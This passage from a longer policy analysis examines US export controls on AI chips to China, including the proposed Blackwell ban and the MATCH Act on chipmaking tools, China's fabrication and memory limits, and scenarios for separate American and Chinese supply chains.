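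Most likely, the H200 decision created the demand for a law, and the scandal stopped Nvidia and the White House from removing it at the end. Attention has therefore probably made Blackwell sales less viable, because Trump could have reversed the earlier refusal at any time, whereas the law would bind him until 2028. Its effect on the H200 is less clear. Sales had stopped by December, but BIS had not withdrawn the January rule, and Bessent was still defending it after the scandal broke.

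### The satellite scandal of the 1990s

Congress has reacted this way to exports to China before. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed just after take-off. Engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, helped review the Chinese investigation of the crash. US officials later concluded that the engineers' advice could also help China improve its missiles.

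The matter became a scandal in 1998, when The New York Times reported that Clinton had approved another Loral satellite launch while the Justice Department was still investigating the company. Loral's chief executive was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. Prosecutors never charged him, but the story stayed in the news for months because it involved China, missiles and campaign money.

Congress returned control of satellite exports to the State Department in the defence act for fiscal 1999, which Clinton signed in October 1998. The act required officials to treat satellites as weapons, even when the customer was an ally. Manufacturers then needed approval for many routine technical discussions with foreign buyers and insurers. Loral settled the government's claims in 2002 and Hughes in 2003, years after Congress had changed the law.

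American manufacturers' share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from roughly 60–80% in the late 1990s to 40–50% by the late 2000s, according to industry estimates that differ in which satellites they count. A European manufacturer began selling satellites without American parts, so China could launch them without Washington's permission. The controls contributed to the American decline, but so did a collapse in demand after the telecommunications boom ended around 2001 and competition from European companies that were getting stronger anyway.

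Congress did not let the president relax the rules until the defence act signed in January 2013, more than 14 years after the original law. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in November 2014. The relaxation did not extend to China, which still cannot buy American satellites or launch them.

The satellite makers' loss of market share is a poor guide to how a ban on Blackwell sales would affect Nvidia. They lost customers in Europe and elsewhere because the law covered every country, whereas the AI Overwatch Act restricts sales only to China and a few other adversaries. The April text also exempts trusted American companies from some licences when they send chips to other countries. The satellite case is more relevant to the Chip Security Act, which would affect buyers everywhere.

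How long the controls lasted is a better guide. The 1998 law had no end date, so the industry had to persuade Congress to change it. The 18-month ban would lapse unless Congress renewed it, and the last regular opportunity would be the defence bill of December 2027. By then the Huang affair may no longer be in the news, and supporters may have to argue for renewal without it.

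## Planning for separate American and Chinese chip supply chains

Companies building chip factories or choosing which chips to write software for have to plan much further ahead than the 18 months the proposed Blackwell ban would last. Many now assume that the American and Chinese supply chains will keep separating, whatever Washington decides about a particular chip.

### How far each layer has separated

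Making and using AI chips involves several industries. Some have largely split into American-led and Chinese halves, while others remain closely connected.

| Layer | Separation by December 2026 | What still joins the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Advanced: Huawei, Alibaba and others design their own AI chips | American design software, Arm's instruction set |
| Manufacturing equipment | Partial: Chinese companies make good etching and deposition tools | Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, and the engineers who service them |
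| Fabrication | Advanced for AI chips, slight for older kinds | SMIC's foreign customers, foreign-owned factories in China |
| Memory | Partial: China makes ordinary memory but little HBM | Stockpiled foreign HBM, Korean factories in China |
| Packaging | Slight | Chinese plants that package foreign companies' chips |
| Software | Fast for running models, slower for training them | CUDA, and free code that works on both sides' chips |
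| Data centres | Growing inside China, slight elsewhere | Chinese companies renting American chips abroad |

One layer of the supply chain can split between the two countries while another stays shared, because their products last for different lengths of time. AI companies replace their chips every few years, so a ban on selling chips hurts quickly. A lithography machine can run for decades. Huawei can therefore design a chip in China and have SMIC make it there on Dutch machines that SMIC bought long before the current dispute. Software differs from both because engineers who convert a program to run on Huawei's chips can copy it to every other user at almost no cost.

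The scarcest part of the supply chain limits how many chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be enough for only about a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output.

Packaging is probably the most neglected part of the supply chain. Tongfu, a Chinese company, packages many of AMD's processors. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, Beijing stopped the company from exporting the chips it packaged in China. Nexperia made most of its silicon in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, and carmakers on several continents soon ran short. These chips were cheap parts, not AI processors, but many data centres need similar parts for their power supplies.

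### China's factories and their limits

SMIC is China's only manufacturer of 7-nanometre-class chips, the kind that Huawei's AI processors need. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for its limited advanced capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this as a more immediate obstacle than the quality of their designs. A new Chinese AI chip may therefore add little to the country's total computing power, because SMIC might have to make fewer of another designer's chips to produce it.

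SMIC's sales are a poor measure of its AI chip production. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but the AI-related products that its co-chief executive credited for the growth were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which are AI accelerators. American customers still provided 7.8% of revenue, or about $250 million. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, quotes unnamed industry observers who think China's switch to domestic chips has become irreversible, but the article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in persuading Washington that its export controls are futile.

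The main technical obstacle is lithography, which prints a chip's circuits with light. The finest half-spacing between lines that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

0.28 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and the factor of 0.28 is close to the practical limit. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of up to 1.35, which gives about 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and commonly have an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 11 nanometres. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

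SMIC gets around this by splitting a fine pattern across several DUV exposures. Each one takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last. If every extra step ruined 1% of the chips, 30 extra steps would leave only 74% working. This method can produce good chips, but fewer of them and at a higher cost. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed that SMIC was still fitting more circuits into the same area, though the chip was well behind foreign rivals in efficiency, according to Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*. China also lacks high-end metrology, the equipment that finds tiny defects, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*.

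Memory is a similar problem. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that only a fraction of the processor dies and HBM stacks for Huawei's Ascend 950 meet the intended standard. Huawei sells many versions of the chip, pairing weaker memory with weaker processors, to use parts it would otherwise throw away. Because two "Ascend 950" chips can therefore differ a good deal, counts of Huawei's chips may overstate their computing power.

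China's leading memory company, CXMT, announced in September that it was mass-producing a fifth generation of ordinary memory and showed two new LPDDR5X chips, a type common in phones. HBM requires better ordinary memory, but its maker also has to stack many thin chips and connect them vertically, and one bad chip can spoil the stack.

Huawei nevertheless expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of its original plan, and intends to release upgrades every year through 2029 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). These are the dates by which Huawei hopes to finish its designs, and how many chips it can sell will still depend on SMIC and on memory. Chinese cloud companies are partly making up for weaker chips by buying "supernodes", in which many chips work as one large machine (Li, 2026, *China AI compute race enters supernode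 era*).

### Software for Huawei's chips

Running models on Ascend chips has become much easier. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarises two hours of operating data that DeepSeek published. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of the replies began within 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, so a 700-token answer would take around five seconds.

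This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can support a commercial AI service, but weaker evidence about how they compare with Nvidia's. DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input from earlier requests, so the chips had far less work to do than 98,000 tokens would normally require. Two hours is also too short to show how often the machines break down.

DeepSeek also published the software, so other Chinese companies can use it. It had released several related tools for Ascend on 30 September, including a version of TileLang, a language for writing kernels. A kernel is a small program for one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Engineers usually write and tune separate kernels for each make of chip. With TileLang, they can write much of the code once and let a compiler, which translates code into a chip's instructions, do more of the work of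 adapting it to each chip.

Shan and Patel describe this as a trade. Huawei needs a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the chips it needs for its models. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

The same work also keeps the two sides connected. DeepSeek's new software runs on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Ascend chips, so a company can adopt it without choosing between them. The Ascend 950 contains small processors that use the instruction set of Arm, a British company.

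Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Huawei's chips refined an existing DeepSeek model, but Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with full training. According to a Chinese research note quoted in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), running models on Huawei's Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips to train new models. If so, Huawei's progress will not immediately make an H200 less valuable to China, and it may even let Chinese laboratories devote every imported chip to training, the work that worries Washington most.

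### Why both sides plan for a break

Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers (Free Malaysia Today, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). They are doing so because of the November rule on remote access. Tencent is considering moving as much as half, but all three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle on an amount (Faisal, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips*, 2026).

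A simple example shows why even a moderate risk of losing access can change a company's plans. Suppose relying on Nvidia saves a Chinese company $300 million a year, but a sudden cutoff would cost it $1 billion in delays and hurried software conversion. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, relying on Nvidia breaks even when:

$1,000 million × *p* = $300 million × (1 − *p*)

That gives a *p* of about 23%. The dollar figures are invented, but after the interruptions of 2025 and 2026, Chinese buyers could easily estimate that the real risk is higher.

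Now suppose the company converts its software in advance, so a cutoff would cost it only $100 million. Nvidia's chips are then worth buying unless the chance of a cutoff is above 75%. Preparing for a cutoff makes a company less dependent on Nvidia but more willing to buy from it when it can. This may explain why the three companies have ordered millions of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards while shifting spending towards Chinese chips.

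Nvidia has the same problem with Beijing, which can discourage customers or block imports after the chips are finished. Nvidia lost billions on unsold H20s in 2025 and now leaves data-centre chip sales to China out of its forecasts. A company that expects no sales in China will reserve little factory capacity for that market, so it may have few chips to offer even if both governments later approve. Chinese customers then have another reason to buy from other suppliers.

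Each side's precautions make the other's look sensible, so the supply chains can keep separating even if neither government wants a complete break. But the separation is slow. Chinese companies still pay high prices for Nvidia's chips, and SMIC could not supply enough replacements in 2027 if they all tried to switch.

### What the MATCH Act asks of toolmakers

American policy covers the machines that make chips as well as finished chips. American companies that make these machines already face stricter limits than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The MATCH Act, another of the three export-control bills in the House's final defence bill, would push allied governments to adopt the same limits.

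The bill has changed since April. The most detailed version is the one put before the House Foreign Affairs Committee that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It sets out these steps:

1. Within 90 days of the act becoming law, American agencies identify "chokepoint" equipment, considering whether China or another adversary makes comparable tools in large numbers. They also list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
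2. American diplomats ask allied governments to control that equipment throughout China, to presume denial of any sale to the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing machines there.
3. Within 240 days, or 300 with a one-time extension, the agencies certify that the allies have done so or name those that have not.
4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to tools from the countries it names.

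If the act became law in late December 2026 on those terms, the deadline would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension. The bill originally gave allies 150 days, and *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported that figure in November. Chinese factories would have a strong incentive to stock up before any deadline, a risk the committee text mentions.

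Step 4 depends on a very broad claim of jurisdiction. The claim could cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content, or one containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* predicts that the act will make the controls almost permanent, because no president alone could remove them. But the committee's version of the act expires after five years. It also lets the agencies lift the American controls on an ally that adopts matching controls, and requires the agencies to reimpose them if the ally later weakens its own.

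### Selling a machine and servicing it

A ban on selling machines stops a Chinese factory from expanding, while a ban on servicing could also shrink the factory it already has. Suppose SMIC has 100 machines of one type. If foreign suppliers stop selling but keep servicing, it still has 100 the next year. If they also stop servicing, and a fifth of the remaining machines fail permanently each year, it has 80 after one year and 33 after five.

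Nobody knows how quickly chipmaking tools in China would fail without foreign maintenance. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to adjust machines and replace parts, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without these staff. ChinaTalk itself is more sceptical, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories or with local contractors if the foreign companies left.

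US rules have barred American toolmakers from servicing China's most advanced factories since October 2022, yet SMIC was making 7-nanometre-class processors for Huawei's phones in 2023. SMIC evidently coped without foreign service for the kinds of machine American companies make, which are mostly etching, deposition and measuring tools. This is only a partial test of losing foreign service, because Chinese etching and deposition tools are already near the standard that advanced chips require, while China has no good substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

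Parts may therefore matter more than engineers. A DUV machine's light source is a laser, which wears out. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. According to ChinaTalk, the act leaves unclear whether these companies could keep delivering lasers. But the committee text names DUV light sources and lasers among the items that agencies should consider for control, so the agencies could probably restrict them. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might then supply replacements, and China also has a large unofficial market in spare parts.

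### Where the allies stand

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding what Dutch companies can export. The Netherlands itself restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023, but Stanciuc reports that its foreign ministry told Politico that measures reaching beyond American borders were "unacceptable between partners". The prime minister, Rob Jetten, said in late November that he would raise the bill with Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

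ASML also has a lot of money at stake. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 and should provide about a fifth in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. If ASML's revenue this year is around $45 billion, that would be all of its sales in China, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who has an obvious interest in opposing limits on sales, argues that they would only make Chinese companies build their own machines faster. Chinese toolmakers already have strong government support and eager customers, so the act would add to their motivation without solving their engineering problems.

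Japan has more varied interests. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, while Tokyo Electron makes the etching and deposition tools that Chinese companies are closest to replacing. If Tokyo Electron had to leave China, it might never win back its customers there, whereas ASML could probably return to a market that still needed its machines. Japan has restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 but, like the Netherlands, still allows servicing.

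South Korea's exposure comes mostly from its memory companies. Samsung makes memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. Both need American permission to send certain tools to those factories, and in 2025 the US government replaced their open-ended permission with yearly approval. The MATCH Act's effect on them would depend on which factories the agencies listed. A list limited to Chinese-owned plants might help Samsung and SK Hynix by holding back their Chinese competitor CXMT, but one that included their own plants would seriously harm them.

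Taiwan has moved closest to the American position. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that Taiwanese firms need government approval to export to. TSMC still makes older kinds of chips in Nanjing, but it depends on American customers for most of its revenue, and Taiwan depends on the United States for much of its security.

Allies have resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies' European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told them to continue, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is likely to cause less anger, because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years and the act threatens companies' profits more than national energy supplies. That is plausible for the act alone, but the Netherlands would be accepting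 a precedent as well as losing sales, since Washington could later use the same legal claim against sales of other Dutch products.

### Malaysia's two AI systems

Countries outside the dispute may not have to choose one side's technology. In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a government AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $480 million), although Trump administration officials had warned it the year before not to buy those chips. The purchase would have been the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI accelerators over American ones, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026).

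In late October, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and asked for American companies to have a role in an AI project. Malaysia is now preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China*, 2026).

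凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), which summarises the same report, gives more detail on the bargaining. Rubio pointed out that Malaysia had let Huawei help build its 5G network after giving a contract to Sweden's Ericsson, and said it should make similar room for American companies in AI. Washington offered $50 million towards the second system. IBM would lead the American group, which includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and US limits on chip exports would not affect the project.

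Malaysia gains some money and a second supplier to fall back on, but it had planned a single platform for all government data, including classified material. Officials now have to decide which data goes into which system and how the two will work together, and they will need staff who can run both. The government was reportedly unhappy with the request. The American offer was a partial success for Washington because it kept a place for Nvidia, although it did not keep Huawei out.

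Other governments may try to get similar offers. Huawei is bidding to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and Washington is preparing a rival bid. Huawei is also considering Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). It still has few chips to spare, but on 30 November it began renting Ascend 950 computing to overseas customers (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). Renting lets it build relationships abroad without giving up the chips. It also puts some pressure on BIS, because the November rule requires licences for advanced American chips going to Malaysia, and slow licensing would help Huawei win customers.

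### What separation might cost

Economists' estimates differ mainly because they assume different kinds of separation. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that if every major region made all the chips it used, this would require at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. Splitting into two blocs would cost less, because the American-led one already includes TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers. China would have to duplicate far more than the United States would.

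A year earlier, BCG had estimated that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue within a few years. BCG assumed that Chinese customers would find other suppliers and that American companies would not find other buyers. The second assumption has been badly wrong for Nvidia during the AI boom, though it may still hold for companies that sell ordinary chips for phones and appliances.

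The International Monetary Fund's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023) reports that a severe division of world trade could reduce global output by up to 7%, and that some countries could lose 8–12% if technology separated too. These figures cover much more than chips, so it would be misleading to quote them against a ban on one company's AI chips.

At the rough prices given earlier, a Chinese buyer would need about $35,000 worth of Ascend 910Cs to match one $24,000 H200, or 46% more, assuming the 910C performs 60% as well. A large company or a government could pay that. The bigger problem for China is that its factories make too few chips, so some computing is unavailable to it at any reasonable price.

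### Three paths

| | Continued sales | A stable ban | Repeated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Licenses older chips on steady terms | Bars the same chips for years | Opens and closes sales every few months |
| Chinese companies | Train on American chips and run models on Chinese ones | Convert fully to Chinese chips | Convert, and buy American chips when they can |
| China's computing power | Higher soon | Lower for several years | Rises in bursts |
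| Huawei's market | Smaller once supply catches up | Nearly all of China | Most of China |
| American leverage | Can threaten to stop | Can offer to resume, if the law allows | Weak, because few people trust an offer to last |

Continued sales would slow the separation of American and Chinese software but probably not of chipmaking equipment, since Beijing will support its toolmakers either way. Sales also depend on Beijing's cooperation. If Chinese officials let in only enough chips for training, the market may never reach the size Nvidia hoped for.

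A stable ban would give Huawei nearly the whole Chinese market. Huawei's ability to supply that market would depend on lithography and memory, so a ban on finished chips would work much better alongside limits on chipmaking tools, such as those in the MATCH Act. Without such limits, a ban would slow China for a few years while its factories expanded.

Repeated reversals in export policy look worst for Washington's stated aims. China still receives some powerful chips, and each interruption leads more Chinese companies to convert their software to run on domestic chips. Unpredictability has some benefit, because it makes Chinese companies pay for two systems and keeps a deal possible, but that benefit shrinks each time a company finishes converting.

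American policy since April 2025 has mostly followed the third path. The defence bill would move policy on Blackwells towards a stable ban until 2028 and leave H200 sales to the administration's discretion. Several events over the next year should show whether policy stays on that path.

| What to watch | Continued sales | A stable ban | Repeated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's forecasts in 2027 | Include Chinese data-centre chips each quarter | Leave them out all year | Change from quarter to quarter |
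| Rented chips after the deadline of 17 February 2027 | BIS licenses most existing customers | BIS refuses most of them | BIS delays or rewrites the rule |
| Tencent's 2027 spending | Stays mostly with Nvidia | Moves mostly to Chinese suppliers | Divides between the two |
| Allied toolmakers | Keep servicing Chinese factories | Withdraw under matching allied rules | Get short extensions |
| The defence bill of December 2027 | Lets the Blackwell ban lapse | Renews it | Adds waivers that a president can use at will |

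A Chinese laboratory training a leading model from scratch on Ascend chips would matter on any of these paths, because training is the main job for which Chinese companies still need Nvidia. Large Chinese orders for American chips would be much less informative, because a company that has already converted its software will still buy Nvidia's chips when they are cheaper or more plentiful, even if it could manage without them.
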